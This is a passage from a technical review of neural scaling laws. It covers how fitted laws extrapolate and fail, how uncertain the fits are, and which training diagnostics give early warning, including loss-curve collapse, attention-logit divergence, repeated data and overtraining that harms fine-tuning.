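Hoffmann and colleagues reported a bend of this kind in their results. They took the lowest loss any of their models reached at each level of compute, split these points into three equal groups by compute, and fitted a line to each group. The lines differed, so small models gave different projections than large ones did. This was one reason they included models with up to 16 billion parameters, but they did not correct their laws for the curvature. *Zero-Shot Performance Prediction for Probabilistic Scaling Laws* (2025) cites this result as a reason to treat a fitted law as specific to its range of compute, and estimates its own law only between 10^18 and 10^20 FLOPs.

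A floor on the loss is enough to make the slope of the raw loss shrink as compute grows, so different slopes in the three groups are not evidence that the law is failing.

Hoffmann and colleagues also found that the best model size grew more slowly at high compute than a power law would predict. The floor cannot explain this, because in the standard formula the best model size is an exact power law of compute regardless of the floor. They warned that even their recommended models might be too large.

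Poorly tuned small runs could cause such a bend. In experiments by Porian and colleagues, errors that mainly affected small models made the best model size grow too fast. A curve with these errors should flatten as they fade at larger scales. Hoffmann and colleagues had already avoided two of these errors by counting all the parameters and matching the learning-rate schedule to each run, but others may have remained. The limited range of models could also cause a bend. The method that used whole training curves included models of up to about 10 billion parameters, so the best size could appear to level off near that limit because no larger model was available.

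Runs with up to 10^21 FLOPs had larger residuals than those with more compute, which suggests that the small runs did not follow the same law as the large ones. Hoffmann and colleagues fitted the formula using the Huber loss, which gives outliers less influence than ordinary least squares does. This reduced the influence of the small runs without dropping them. When they changed a setting to give large errors more weight, the formula fitted the small runs too closely and predicted the larger ones poorly.

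They thought this weighting and the curvature together explained why the standard formula recommended smaller models than their other two methods did. The later correction by Besiroglu and colleagues makes this less likely, because it removed most of the difference without changing the formula.

A moderate bend would not have affected the Chinchilla model much. If the exponent for model size fell from 0.50 to 0.45 above 10^21 FLOPs, the best model at Gopher's compute would be 27 percent smaller than the straight line predicts. According to the refitted formula, an error of this size in the split between model size and data raises the loss by only about 0.05 percent. But the effect grows with the distance extrapolated. Hoffmann and colleagues had only two comparable runs at large scale, with none in between to show whether the bend continued.

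*Unified Neural Scaling Laws* provides the strongest evidence that the standard formula misses something in these data. It tested several formulas on the original Chinchilla results. When extrapolated to larger runs, the standard formula had a typical error of 1.7 percent in the loss, compared with 0.4 percent for the paper's own formula. The new formula allows both for breaks and for interactions between model size and data, like those Videau and colleagues found in their own runs, so either or both could explain the improvement.

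### Can a flexible formula fit anything?

With enough segments, a broken power law can fit any smooth curve, so a close fit proves nothing. Caballero and colleagues concede this, but they cite the accuracy of their extrapolations as evidence and say that most curves need only a few breaks. This is a fair defence of the formula as a forecasting tool. It gives less support to their suggestion that broken power laws may be the true form of most neural scaling, since a convenient approximation could also extrapolate well.

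*Unified Neural Scaling Laws* (2026), which has the same lead author, tests the objection more directly. It extends the broken power law to several quantities at once, such as model size, dataset size and training steps. With two quantities and one break, its basic building block is

y = b N^(−p₀) D^(−q₀) [1 + (N^(p₁) D^(q₁)/d)^(1/f)]^(−f)

The break occurs where N^(p₁) D^(q₁) equals d, so the amount of data at which it occurs depends on the size of the model. The full formula adds terms for limits set by a single resource, for random guessing, for overfitting, and for settings such as the learning rate that can be too high or too low.

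The paper compared this formula with three simplified versions of it. The full formula extrapolated best on eight of nine language tasks and on 61 percent of 23 image tasks, where the best simplified version led on 22 percent. All four can approximate the same range of curves if they have enough breaks, so flexibility alone cannot explain the full formula's advantage, which must come from how it combines limits and breaks.

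Like the old formula, the new one needs data from near a break to predict what happens beyond it. In the sparse parity experiments described in the first section, it extrapolated past a break only if some fitted points lay close to that break. But when several quantities can vary, a developer may be able to get close to the break with less compute by changing the balance between them. If a break occurred where N × D² reached a certain value, for example, a model 100 times smaller would cross it with ten times the data and a tenth of the compute. This would not work for a break that depends on model size alone.

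*RoboJEPA* (Zholus, Beltran-Velez and colleagues, 2026) reports a test by a different group. The models predict how a robot's actions will change what its cameras see. The group fitted four formulas to the errors of models with 22 million to 2 billion parameters, then used them to predict the errors of models with 4 and 8 billion. DROID is a set of recordings from a real robot, and RoboCasa is a simulated kitchen.

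| Formula | Extrapolation error, DROID | Extrapolation error, RoboCasa |
|---|---|---|
| Power law with a floor | 0.0020 | 0.0037 |
| Second-order power law | 0.0006 | 0.0014 |
| Broken power law, one break | 0.0010 | 0.0018 |
| Unified law, one break | 0.0014 | 0.0057 |

At the largest scale, the predicted quantity is about 0.22 for DROID and 0.18 for RoboCasa, so these errors range from about 0.3 to 3 percent. The broken power law had half the error of the ordinary power law, but a simpler formula had an even lower error. The unified law did worse than the ordinary power law on RoboCasa, but it was designed for several inputs and here had only compute.

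The winning formula is L = E + A C^(α − γ ln C). Its exponent changes steadily with compute rather than at a particular scale, and the local slope of the error above the floor is α − 2γ ln C. With the constants fitted to DROID, the slope steepens from −0.14 at the smallest training run to −0.53 at the largest. Below about 9 × 10^17 FLOPs, the fitted formula predicts that error rises with compute, which makes no sense as a general law. But it has only four constants, two fewer than the broken power law, which may be why it predicted the larger models better.

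Zholus and colleagues chose this formula because it gave the best predictions for the 4- and 8-billion-parameter models, so those models no longer test it independently. It could be less accurate at the next scale up.

The choice of formula also changes how much improvement appears to remain. For RoboCasa, the ordinary power law gives an error floor of 0.075, less than half the largest model's error. The second-order law gives 0.171, and the broken power law gives nearly the same value. Zholus and colleagues concluded that their models were close to saturation under their current training method and data. They then changed the final phase of training to have the models predict ten steps ahead instead of two, and added higher-resolution video. The fitted floor fell, so at least part of the levelling-off was due to how the models had been trained.

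## How uncertain an extrapolated fit is

Two training runs that differ only in their random starting weights and data order end with slightly different losses. This noise affects the fitted constants and therefore the forecast. Even when the noise is small, the runs may not determine the constants (a problem of identifiability), because quite different combinations can give nearly the same losses over the fitted range. The formula may also be wrong, for example because it lacks a loss floor or leaves out a break.

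An ordinary confidence interval accounts for noise and poorly determined constants, but not for a wrong formula. In the bootstrap, a common way to calculate the interval, the developer draws a random sample from the completed runs, allowing repeats, fits the law to it and records the forecast. After thousands of repetitions, the middle 95 percent of the forecasts form the interval. Noise makes the forecasts differ, and they differ more when the data determine the constants poorly. But every repetition uses the same formula, so an error in the formula shifts all the forecasts together without widening the interval.

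The worked example from the first section shows how misleading a narrow interval can be. Suppose the developer adds two runs between the original three, and repeated runs typically differ by 0.3 percent. A straight line fitted to the logarithms of the five losses gives a 95 percent interval of 1.57 to 1.62 for the large run, but the formula that generated the data gives 1.97. Repeating every run 100 times would make the interval ten times narrower, and it would still exclude 1.97.

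### How the floor and the exponent trade off

Adding a floor to the formula removes this error but makes the constants harder to determine. The two laws below have different floors and exponents, and x is the compute divided by that of the smallest run:

- Low floor: L = 1.65 + 1.377 x^(−0.148)
- High floor: L = 1.95 + 1.089 x^(−0.213)

| Compute (FLOPs) | Actual loss | Low floor | High floor |
|---|---|---|---|
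| 6 × 10^18 | 3.033 | 3.027 | 3.039 |
| 1.9 × 10^19 | 2.807 | 2.811 | 2.802 |
| 6 × 10^19 | 2.624 | 2.629 | 2.617 |
| 1.9 × 10^20 | 2.474 | 2.476 | 2.472 |
| 6 × 10^20 | 2.352 | 2.347 | 2.358 |
| 6 × 10^21 | 2.172 | 2.145 | 2.200 |
| 6 × 10^22 | 2.053 | 2.002 | 2.103 |
| 6 × 10^23 | 1.973 | 1.901 | 2.044 |

Both laws fit all five small runs to within 0.3 percent, so with this much noise the developer has no reason to reject either. At 1,000 times the compute of the largest small run, their forecasts differ by 7 percent. If the low-floor law were right, about one-twentieth of the planned compute would be enough to reach the loss that the high-floor law predicts for the full run.

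The two laws agree on the small runs because the data mainly determine how fast the loss falls with the logarithm of compute. This rate is the exponent multiplied by the loss above the floor. At the middle run it is 0.148 × 0.98 for one law and 0.213 × 0.67 for the other, both about 0.14. Only the curvature of the loss can separate the exponent from the floor, and over a hundredfold range of compute the two curvatures differ so little that noise can hide the difference. The textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) also warns that an error in the floor can distort the estimated exponent.

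One extra run at 6 × 10^21 FLOPs would easily distinguish these two laws, because their predictions there differ by about eight times the noise. Repeating the existing runs would help much less, since the laws differ by at most about 0.012 within the fitted range.

### Near-equal fits to real runs

The same trade-off occurs in the standard formula, which has five constants. Videau and colleagues found the floor especially hard to estimate because the other constants can shift to offset a change in it. They also warn that the fitting error changes so little between neighbouring solutions that a fitting program can easily stop too early.

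Mlodozeniec and Frei measured how much extrapolations can differ between fits that match the same training runs. They used four published sets of runs, including the reconstructed Chinchilla runs and runs from the Llama 3 and Delphi projects. For each set, they fitted the standard formula in the usual way, by starting a local search from many combinations of constants and keeping the best result. They then looked for other constants that fitted the runs at least as well. At 300 times the largest training compute, the most extreme of these fits differed by a factor of 14 to 146 in the compute they implied for reaching a given loss.

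Part of this spread came from the search itself, which returned fits with errors 2 to 180 percent above the lowest possible. To establish the lowest possible error, Mlodozeniec and Frei used a method called branch and bound:

1. Divide the possible values of the constants into boxes. They write the formula so that increasing any constant can only raise the predicted losses.
2. The two opposite corners of a box then give the lowest and highest prediction for each run, and hence a limit on how well any constants in the box could fit.
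3. Discard a box if even this limit is worse than the best fit found so far. Split the remaining boxes and repeat.

The method can also bound the forecasts of all the near-optimal fits. For a law with three constants, each bound took less than a minute to compute. The five-constant formula required too much computation, so the factors of 14 to 146 come from a less thorough search and could be too small.

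The analysis treats each measured loss as exact and gives no probabilities, so these ranges aren't confidence intervals. A forecast can still be accurate when the range is wide. Marin's forecast, described in the first section, was accurate even though the Delphi runs it came from also allow widely different fits. But the range shows that a good fit alone cannot justify a precise forecast. A developer who relies on one needs other evidence, such as successful forecasts made with the same procedure.

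### The Chinchilla intervals

Hoffmann and colleagues reported an interval of 0.454 to 0.455 for the model-size exponent. Besiroglu and colleagues calculated that intervals this narrow would require more than 600,000 training runs, while Hoffmann and colleagues probably made fewer than 500. The width of an interval shrinks with the square root of the number of runs, so 500 runs should have given one about 35 times wider, or roughly 0.035. When extrapolating from 10^21 FLOPs to Gopher's compute, this wider interval makes the model size uncertain by about 12 percent in either direction, instead of 0.3 percent.

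Even the wider interval would have missed the corrected exponent of 0.51, which is about 0.056 higher than the original. The original was wrong because the fitting program stopped too early. Stopping early can also make an interval too narrow, because the program may end near the same place whichever runs are in the bootstrap sample. A developer can check for this by starting the program from several points and seeing whether it reaches the same solution.

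Besiroglu and colleagues also found that rounding the published constants substantially biased the law's predictions. Small changes in an exponent matter because the exponent applies to a very large number. At 10^12 tokens, changing β by 0.005 changes the data term by about 15 percent.

Despite these problems, *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* confirmed the practical advice under several kinds of perturbation. The runs can determine the best balance between parameters and data fairly well even when they leave the separate constants uncertain.

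For many other scaling laws, readers cannot do a similar check. *(Mis)Fitting* (Li, Kudugunta and Zettlemoyer, 2025) surveyed more than 50 papers on scaling trends. Of these, 45 described the trend with a power law, but most left out details needed to reproduce the result. The papers used different equations, training setups and fitting methods. Li and colleagues showed in their own analysis that such choices can change a study's conclusions, and they propose a checklist of what to report. An interval from one analysis doesn't include the variation from choices other reasonable analysts would make, so a developer should also refit the runs with other defensible choices and compare the forecasts.

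### Why curves bend at finite budgets

Zhao and Ren use a theoretical model to explain why a loss curve can bend even after one subtracts the floor. In their model, a network learns many patterns of decreasing importance, and a larger network captures more of them. The excess loss due to limited model size is then approximately a sum of three power laws:

A₀N^(−α) + A₁N^(−(α+Δ₁)) − A₂N^(−(α+Δ₂))

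The main term comes from the patterns that the network misses. The term with A₁ corrects for the geometry of the data, and the negative term comes from regularisation, which weakens what the network learns about patterns near the limit of its capacity. Both corrections shrink faster than the main term, so the curve eventually approaches a single power law. Before that, they change the local slope in opposite directions, so the slope can start shallower than α, become steeper and then approach α.

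Mixed training data can cause a bend that gets worse with scale. Web text, code and mathematics may each have their own exponent, and the data that the model learns more slowly eventually accounts for most of the loss. Suppose two parts of the data contribute equally to the excess loss at first, with exponents of 0.85 and 0.18, the highest and lowest that Zhao and Ren use in one of their simulations. The combined slope is 0.52 at the start, 0.30 with ten times more data and 0.21 with 100 times more. A line fitted near the start would predict far too low a loss at larger scales. Developers can check for this by measuring the loss separately on each kind of data.

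### Why adding terms can make a forecast worse

Over a narrow range, the three power-law terms are too similar for a fit to separate them reliably, even when a bend suggests fitting all three. Zhao and Ren illustrate this with the five smallest language models in the open Pythia suite, which have 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. With their assumed Δ₁ of 0.125, the ratio between the first two terms changes by only about 45 percent over this range, so increasing one term and reducing the other leaves the predicted losses almost unchanged. Noise can therefore cause large, opposite errors in the two terms, which nearly cancel within the fitted range but not beyond it.

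The condition number measures how much a fit can amplify small errors in the data. Zhao and Ren prove that when the range is narrow, halving its logarithmic width at least quadruples a lower limit on this number, even if the gaps between the exponents are known. A formula with a floor and three free power laws has seven constants. If the data follow a single power law, some combinations of these constants can change without affecting the predictions to first order, however many runs the developer adds.

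Even three constants are hard to estimate from a narrow range. Zhao and Ren subtract neighbouring losses to remove the floor, as in the first section, and give a formula for the resulting error in the exponent. In the worked example, three runs spaced a factor of 10 apart in compute give an exponent of 0.178 with a standard error of about 0.026. The exponents of the two laws in the table above fall on either side of this estimate, each only slightly more than one standard error away. If the runs were a factor of 3.2 apart, the standard error would rise to about 0.084, nearly half the exponent.

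Zhao and Ren then used the five small Pythia models to predict the loss of the three largest, which have 2.8, 6.9 and 12 billion parameters. They tested models trained on the original dataset and on a version without duplicates, measuring loss on LAMBADA, a test in which a model predicts the last word of a passage.

| Constants in the fit | Error on small models | Error on large models | Error on large models, no duplicates | Condition number |
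|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 (no floor) | 4.7% | 22.0% | 22.1% | 2.25 |
| 3 (with a floor) | 2.7% | 5.9% | 10.2% | 32 |
| 5 | 2.1% | 33.4% | 23.3% | 97,700 |

The five-constant fit was the most accurate on the small models and the least accurate on the large ones. Its enormous condition number was a warning sign before anyone looked at the large models. But the two-constant fit had the lowest condition number and still failed, because it had no floor. The condition number can therefore show that the data cannot determine the constants, but not that the formula is wrong. Even the best fit had errors of 6 to 10 percent, which is far too inaccurate for planning a large run.

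### Narrow intervals around different answers

The second test used the 245 reconstructed Chinchilla runs. Zhao and Ren fitted the 221 runs with at most 4 billion parameters and predicted the 24 larger ones. The table shows the exponent relating the best model size to compute. In the log-quadratic fit, the logarithm of the loss can curve as model size and data grow.

| Fit | Exponent | 90% interval | Error on larger models with loss up to 3.15 |
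|---|---|---|---|
| Power law, all small runs | 0.671 | 0.664–0.678 | 1.92% |
| Power law, small runs with loss up to 3.15 | 0.557 | 0.547–0.566 | 1.34% |
| Log-quadratic, same small runs | 0.529 | 0.522–0.535 | 0.79% |
| Runs of all sizes with loss up to 3.15 | 0.484 | 0.476–0.488 | – |

None of these intervals overlap. They include only the error from reading the data points off a published chart, so they leave out most of the uncertainty that matters to a developer. The first estimate is 0.187 higher than the estimate from runs of all sizes, and that difference is more than 13 times the width of the first estimate's interval.

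Dropping the runs with high losses brought the exponent much closer to the full-sample value. Zhao and Ren suspected that these runs had been too short or poorly tuned, but they could not check because the data don't include learning-rate schedules. Dropping these runs improved the predicted loss only when similar runs were left out of the test. When the test included all 24 larger models, dropping the high-loss small runs raised the power law's error from 1.96 to 2.34 percent. A developer should therefore decide which runs to exclude before seeing how the choice affects the forecast, preferably based on how the runs were trained.

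### Methods that predict a range of outcomes

Some newer methods predict a probability distribution for future performance instead of a single curve. Lee and colleagues trained one such method, a prior-data fitted network, on artificial curves from several formulas. Its distribution can therefore include some of the uncertainty about which formula is right, unlike the interval from a single fit.

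Lee and colleagues excluded falling curves with unexpected breaks from their model's training, so its intervals would not be expected to widen before such a break. The intervals therefore apply only if the last visible trend continues. To allow for breaks, a forecaster would need to know how often they occur. If 10 percent of comparable runs had an unexpected break before the target scale, an interval that excluded those outcomes could not contain more than 90 percent of results.

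*Zero-Shot Performance Prediction for Probabilistic Scaling Laws* uses Gaussian processes, which predict unknown curves from related ones and give an uncertainty for each prediction. In its main example, the curves come from up to 30 small language models with different widths and numbers of layers. The method predicts the curves of untrained models, fits a scaling law to the best losses, and repeats this many times to get a distribution of laws. It can also pick the next model to train by how much that would reduce the uncertainty. But each fitted law is a straight line on logarithmic axes with no floor on the loss, so the distribution reflects uncertainty about the missing curves, not about whether the line continues beyond the data.

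*Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (Hu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) replaces the fixed formula with NeuNeu, a network that learns from real training runs to predict accuracy on 66 tasks. NeuNeu takes a model's accuracy so far and the probabilities the model assigns to 256,000 individual tokens, and outputs percentiles for the model's future accuracy. Hu and colleagues trained it on 144 runs of models with 90 million to 1 billion parameters, then gave it the first 20 percent of new runs and had it predict the rest.

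The method's average error was 1.99 percentage points. Logistic curves that predict accuracy from loss had an average error of 3.56 points, even though they were given the true future loss. The method also worked on models with up to 12 billion parameters and on one with a different architecture. About 90 percent of the improvement came from learning from past accuracy curves and 10 percent from the token probabilities.

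The range between NeuNeu's 10th and 90th percentiles contained 77.6 percent of the results, close to the intended 80 percent. But this average could hide failures at breaks. If 5 percent of the results followed a sudden change and the range contained only a fifth of those, it could still reach 77.6 percent overall by containing 80.6 percent of the others. To see whether the range widens before a break, one would need to measure separately how often it contains the results just after sudden changes.

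NeuNeu also needs the first fifth of the run it is predicting, so it can help a developer decide whether to stop a large run early but cannot give a warning before the run starts.

### Testing on held-out runs

A held-out test can reveal that the formula is wrong, which a confidence interval cannot do. As in the earlier test based on Lepage's plots, the developer predicts the larger completed runs from the smaller ones and checks how the error grows with the ratio of the predicted run's compute to that of the largest run in the fit.

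In the worked example, a straight line fitted to the three smallest of the five runs predicts losses that are 1.5 percent too low at a distance of 3.2 and 3.7 percent too low at a distance of 10. Both errors are much larger than the noise, have the same sign and grow with distance, as a wrong formula would be expected to produce. If the developer ignored them and extended a line through all five runs by a factor of 1,000, the forecast would be 19 percent too low.

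The test gives little information about extrapolations longer than those it covers. A developer whose runs span a factor of 100 in compute can fit the lower factor of 10 and test an extrapolation by another factor of 10, but cannot test one by a factor of 1,000. Testing longer extrapolations leaves fewer runs and a narrower range for the fit, so part of the extra error comes from poorly determined constants. *Delphi Midtraining Interactive Scaling* shows this effect in runs from a later phase of training. Removing the largest of the small runs from the fit worsens the predictions at 10^21 and 10^22 FLOPs, and removing more makes the fit collapse.

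The strictest held-out test is a forecast made before the large run finishes, because the developer cannot adjust the formula to match the result. The *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes an early success. OpenAI fitted a power law with a floor to models that used at most one ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute, then used it to predict GPT-4's final loss on a collection of internal code. OpenAI made the prediction shortly after training began, without using any results from the run, and the final loss was close to it.

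OpenAI also predicted GPT-4's score on HumanEval, a set of programming problems, from models that used at most one-thousandth of the compute. It left out the 15 hardest problems and sorted the rest into six groups by difficulty. The forecasts were accurate for most groups, but GPT-4 did slightly worse than predicted on the easiest one. Outsiders cannot repeat the analysis, because OpenAI did not publish the sizes of the models or the compute they used.

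The pre-registered Delphi forecast is easier to examine because Marin published the small runs, the larger test runs and their intermediate checkpoints. The largest model had 25 billion parameters and was trained on 600 billion tokens. Marin also repeated some of the larger runs with different random seeds, so readers can compare forecast errors with the noise between runs.

These successes show that long extrapolations can work, but they don't show how often, since developers have more reason to publish accurate forecasts than failed ones. A single success is also weak evidence for a method. A method that fails 30 percent of the time has a 70 percent chance of succeeding on its first attempt, but only about a 3 percent chance of succeeding ten times in a row.

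## Training experiments that look for early signs of failure

A scaling law fitted to final losses uses one number from each training run, but each run also produces a loss curve with thousands of points. Developers can record other quantities during training, such as the size of the gradients, which the optimiser uses to adjust each parameter. Some of these quantities change before the final loss does, and some reveal damage that never appears in the pretraining loss.

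### Predicting that a larger model will diverge

Sometimes a large model's loss starts rising partway through training, even though smaller models trained stably with the same settings. A scaling law cannot predict this divergence because it assumes that the large run will also be stable.

Wortsman, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Small-scale proxies for large-scale Transformer training instabilities*, found a way to study training instabilities with little compute. They trained transformers with as few as 2.4 million parameters, using learning rates from 0.0003 to 0.3. (The learning rate sets the size of each adjustment to the parameters.) At high learning rates, the small models failed in the same ways as large ones, and the same remedies worked.

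One of these failures starts in the attention layers, which determine how much each token draws on the tokens before it. Each layer computes a score, called an attention logit, for each pair of tokens and converts the scores into weights that add up to 1. A token whose score is 10 higher than another's gets about 22,000 times the weight. If the scores grow too large, nearly all the weight goes to a single token and training fails.

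Wortsman and colleagues recorded the largest attention score in the first layer after 2,000 of the 100,000 training steps. For each learning rate, they fitted a quadratic curve to the growth of this score with model size. Every run with a score above about 10,000 had diverged. At a learning rate of 0.01, the curve predicted that the next model, with 4.8 billion parameters, would cross this threshold. They trained it, and it diverged with a score close to the prediction.

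This warning came before the large run began, but it depended on a threshold learned from runs that had already failed. To see whether a developer could find the threshold another way, Wortsman and colleagues set the scores in a 10-million-parameter model to chosen sizes. The loss worsened at scores of around 1,000, and by 10,000 it was higher than that of a model with all its attention and feed-forward layers removed.

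"Small-scale proxies for large-scale Transformer training instabilities" describes experiments that looked for problems nobody had reported. The AdamW optimiser divides each update by the typical size of recent gradients plus a small constant, normally 10^(-8), that prevents division by zero. The constant has little effect when gradients are much larger than it, but it halves the update when they are the same size. Gradients shrank as models and learning rates grew, reaching about 10^(-8) in the largest runs. Lowering the constant to 10^(-15) improved the loss of a 4.8-billion-parameter model. Without this change, updates would have become too small as models grew, and the resulting bend in the scaling curve could have been mistaken for a limit of the data.

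Both faults are procedural and have simple fixes. The attention scores can be fixed by normalising the numbers the layer uses to compute them. The method has been less thoroughly tested as a forecasting tool, with only one successful prediction, that the 4.8-billion-parameter model would diverge. It also covers slow divergence but not sudden spikes in the loss, and a developer has to know which internal quantity to track.

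### Loss curves that collapse onto one another

Comparing whole loss curves can reveal a fault without the developer knowing its cause in advance. Qiu, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Collapse Reveals Universal Dynamics in Compute-Optimally Trained Neural Networks*, rescaled the curves of models of different sizes as follows:

ℓ(x) = (L(x) − E) / (L(1) − E)

Here x is the fraction of the run completed, L(x) is the loss at that point, and E is the estimated loss floor. Every rescaled curve therefore ends at 1. For transformers with about 10 to 80 million parameters, trained on chess games or small images, the rescaled curves were nearly identical, which physicists call a collapse.

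Under the standard formula, the losses due to limited model size and limited data stay in a fixed proportion as compute-optimal models grow. With the refitted Chinchilla constants, the loss due to limited data is 0.95 times the loss due to limited model size at the end of every compute-optimal run. If the formula also described the loss partway through a run, the excess loss after a tenth of the training would be 1.64 times its final value, whatever the size of the model. Qiu and colleagues found that a formula of this type fitted their curves well when the learning rate was constant. A decaying learning rate changes the shape of the curves, but by nearly the same amount for every model.

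Suppose a developer increases the number of training tokens too quickly with model size N, as N^1.2 instead of N^0.95. When the model is ten times larger, its final loss is only about 0.1 percent above the best possible for the compute used, but its rescaled loss curve is 4 percent too low a tenth of the way through the run. Noise of 0.3 percent between runs would hide the difference in final loss but not the difference in the curve.

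Qiu and colleagues saw the same downward shift in their chess models when they raised this exponent from 1.02 to 1.2. In another test, they trained seven-layer networks of increasing width on an artificial task and kept the learning rate constant instead of adjusting it to the width. The smaller networks had virtually the same final losses either way, so a fit to those losses would have shown no problem, but their rescaled curves already differed.

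The comparison is sensitive partly because rescaling removes noise. A run with an unusually high loss near the end of training usually finishes with a high loss too, so dividing its curve by its own final excess loss cancels much of the deviation. When the learning rate decayed to zero, the rescaled curves of different models differed by less than repeated runs of one model did, in some cases for the whole second half of training. A developer can therefore make the comparison without repeating every run.

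Collapse is a weaker test for intrinsic breaks. Qiu and colleagues prove that the curves can collapse exactly only if the compute-optimal loss, minus the floor, follows a power law, so a visible bend in the law should also disturb the collapse. But in the toy model described earlier, where models run out of features to learn at size M, the curves would collapse perfectly until the models reached M, because the fitted floor hides the approaching limit.

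### Checking a large run against a small one

Bergsma, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling with Collapse*, tested the method on language models with up to 3.9 billion parameters. They found that curves collapse when every model has the same number of tokens per parameter, the same shape of learning-rate schedule, and the same fraction of the run over which the optimiser averages its updates. This fraction is B/(ηλD), where B is the batch size in tokens, η is the learning rate, λ is the weight decay and D is the total number of training tokens. They divided each curve by its final loss without subtracting a floor, because this aligned their curves best.

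The final loss is unknown while a run is in progress, so Bergsma and colleagues estimated it by choosing the value that best aligned the run's curve between 25 and 50 percent of training with the curve of a smaller, completed run.

The method found a real fault in a model with 1.8 billion parameters. Viewed alone, the model's training loss rose visibly only after 90 percent of the run, and only when smoothed. Compared with the loss curve of a 500-million-parameter model, it had begun to drift at around 60 percent, about 126 billion tokens earlier in a run of 421 billion (234 tokens per parameter). The drift began when the run restarted on a new allocation of computers, which led the team to a numerical error that occurred only at certain batch sizes. After they fixed the error and restarted from before the drift, the new curve closely followed the smaller model's.

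Some departures were harmless or had ordinary explanations. The models trained on 20 tokens per parameter differed slightly early on, which Bergsma and colleagues attribute to their different warmup lengths. At 234 tokens per parameter, the larger models drifted late in training because their training loss fell unusually fast, while their held-out loss stayed on course. The Llama 2 loss curves do not collapse onto one another because Meta did not keep the tokens per parameter or the averaging period constant across sizes. Developers who want to use this check must plan the whole family of models to keep both constant.

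Collapse also lets developers reject bad settings early. Bergsma and colleagues used partial curves to predict the final losses of runs with different weight decays. They could choose a nearly optimal setting after 30 percent of training for a model with 1.7 billion parameters, and after 10 percent for one with 3.3 billion. Picking the run with the lowest loss so far failed for the smaller model.

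This check gives a warning during the large run, whereas the attention-score forecast is made before it. The check is best at finding faults that are absent from the small reference run, because the two curves can agree if both runs have the same fault.

### Repeated data

When a developer runs out of new text, further training has to repeat old text, which helps less each time. The standard scaling formula counts repeated tokens the same as new ones. In 2023, Muennighoff and colleagues replaced the number of tokens in the formula with an effective number that levels off exponentially as repeats accumulate. If the decay constant were ten passes, for example, the first repeat would be worth about 95 percent of an equal amount of new text, and the tenth about 39 percent. All the repeats together would be worth at most ten times the original dataset.

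*Practical Scaling Laws* treats repetition differently. Its formula separates the total number of examples processed, T, from the number of unique examples, D:

L = E + (L₀ − E) × h/(1 + h), with h = a/N^α + b/T^β + c N^γ/D^δ

L₀, the loss of a model that has learned nothing, is about 10.4 for a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens. The three terms of h represent a model that is too small, training that is too short, and a model that is too large for its unique data. When h is small, the formula reduces to the standard formula plus the third term.

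The third term grows with N, so for any fixed dataset the loss rises beyond a certain model size, however long the training. Setting the derivative to zero shows that this size grows as D^(δ/(α+γ)). With the exponents in the paper's illustrative example (α = 0.34, γ = 0.5 and δ = 1), ten times as much unique data makes this size about 15 times larger. For classifiers trained on all 60,000 handwritten digits in the MNIST dataset, the best size was around 250,000 parameters.

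To test extrapolation, the paper fitted each formula to the runs that used less compute, then predicted the loss for roughly the 10 percent that used the most. The table gives the typical error in the logarithm of the loss, where 0.01 means the predicted loss is off by about 1 percent.

| Runs | Standard formula | Muennighoff's formula | New formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinchilla, almost no repetition | 0.023 | 0.019 | 0.008 |
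| Muennighoff's language models, repeated text | 0.093 | 0.083 | 0.060 |
| CIFAR-100 image classifiers | 0.156 | 0.091 | 0.083 |
| MNIST image classifiers | 0.331 | 0.335 | 0.127 |
| TinyStories language models | 0.167 | 0.079 | 0.183 |

The new formula had the lowest error in 16 of 18 tests, including those that held out the largest datasets instead of the runs that used the most compute. But its errors on repeated data were still large. Its 6 percent error on Muennighoff's models is far more than a developer could tolerate when planning a large run, and on TinyStories it did worse than the standard formula. The tests also extrapolate only to the top of an existing grid of training runs.

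Developers can test early for harm from repeated data because reaching the harmful regime takes little compute. The overfitting term depends on the model's size and the number of unique examples, so a small model trained for many passes over a tiny dataset can show overfitting within a short run. The paper's training experiments took only about 206 GPU-hours. The developer also knows in advance how much unique data the large run will have. This makes overfitting the easiest intrinsic break to anticipate, although the fitted constants hold only for one kind of data, one architecture and one training recipe.

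### When longer pretraining harms the finished model

Developers usually fine-tune a pretrained model on a smaller, specialised dataset before releasing it, for example to teach it to follow instructions. A pretraining scaling law can remain accurate while the fine-tuned model gets worse.

Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025), in *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, found that longer pretraining can make a model perform worse after fine-tuning. They fine-tuned checkpoints from different points in the pretraining of OLMo-1B, an open model with about a billion parameters, to follow instructions. The base model kept improving up to 3 trillion tokens, but after fine-tuning, the 3-trillion-token version scored up to 3 percent lower on an instruction-following test than the 2.3-trillion-token version, and about 2 percent lower on several standard benchmarks. Its overall performance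 had dropped to the level of a model pretrained on half as much text.

These checkpoints came from one run with a falling learning rate, so more training also meant a lower learning rate. To separate the two, Springer and colleagues trained new models with 15 to 90 million parameters on 4 to 128 billion tokens, and lowered the learning rate to zero in every run. They then added random noise to the parameters or fine-tuned the models. The same disturbance raised the loss on the kind of text they were first trained on more in models that had trained for longer.

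The harm appears when this growing sensitivity outweighs the improvement from further pretraining. In the made-up example below, each doubling of the data improves the base model less than the last one did but doubles the damage from fine-tuning.

| Pretraining data | Loss before fine-tuning | Increase from fine-tuning | Loss after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1× | 3.00 | 0.02 | 3.02 |
| 2× | 2.94 | 0.04 | 2.98 |
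| 4× | 2.90 | 0.08 | 2.98 |
| 8× | 2.87 | 0.16 | 3.03 |

The second column shows no sign of trouble, but the third does from the start. A developer can obtain similar numbers without extra pretraining by adding a fixed amount of noise to successive checkpoints and measuring how much the loss rises. This test can show the trend during the large run, or beforehand in small models trained on as many tokens per parameter. However, noise is only a substitute for fine-tuning, and the point at which harm begins depends on how strongly fine-tuning changes the model. A lower fine-tuning learning rate delays the harm but can leave the model worse at the new task.

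Springer and colleagues did not see the effect in OLMo-7B at up to 3 trillion tokens. That is about 430 tokens per parameter, compared with about 3,000 for OLMo-1B, so the larger model may not have trained for long enough to show it. They leave open whether the effect would appear with more data.

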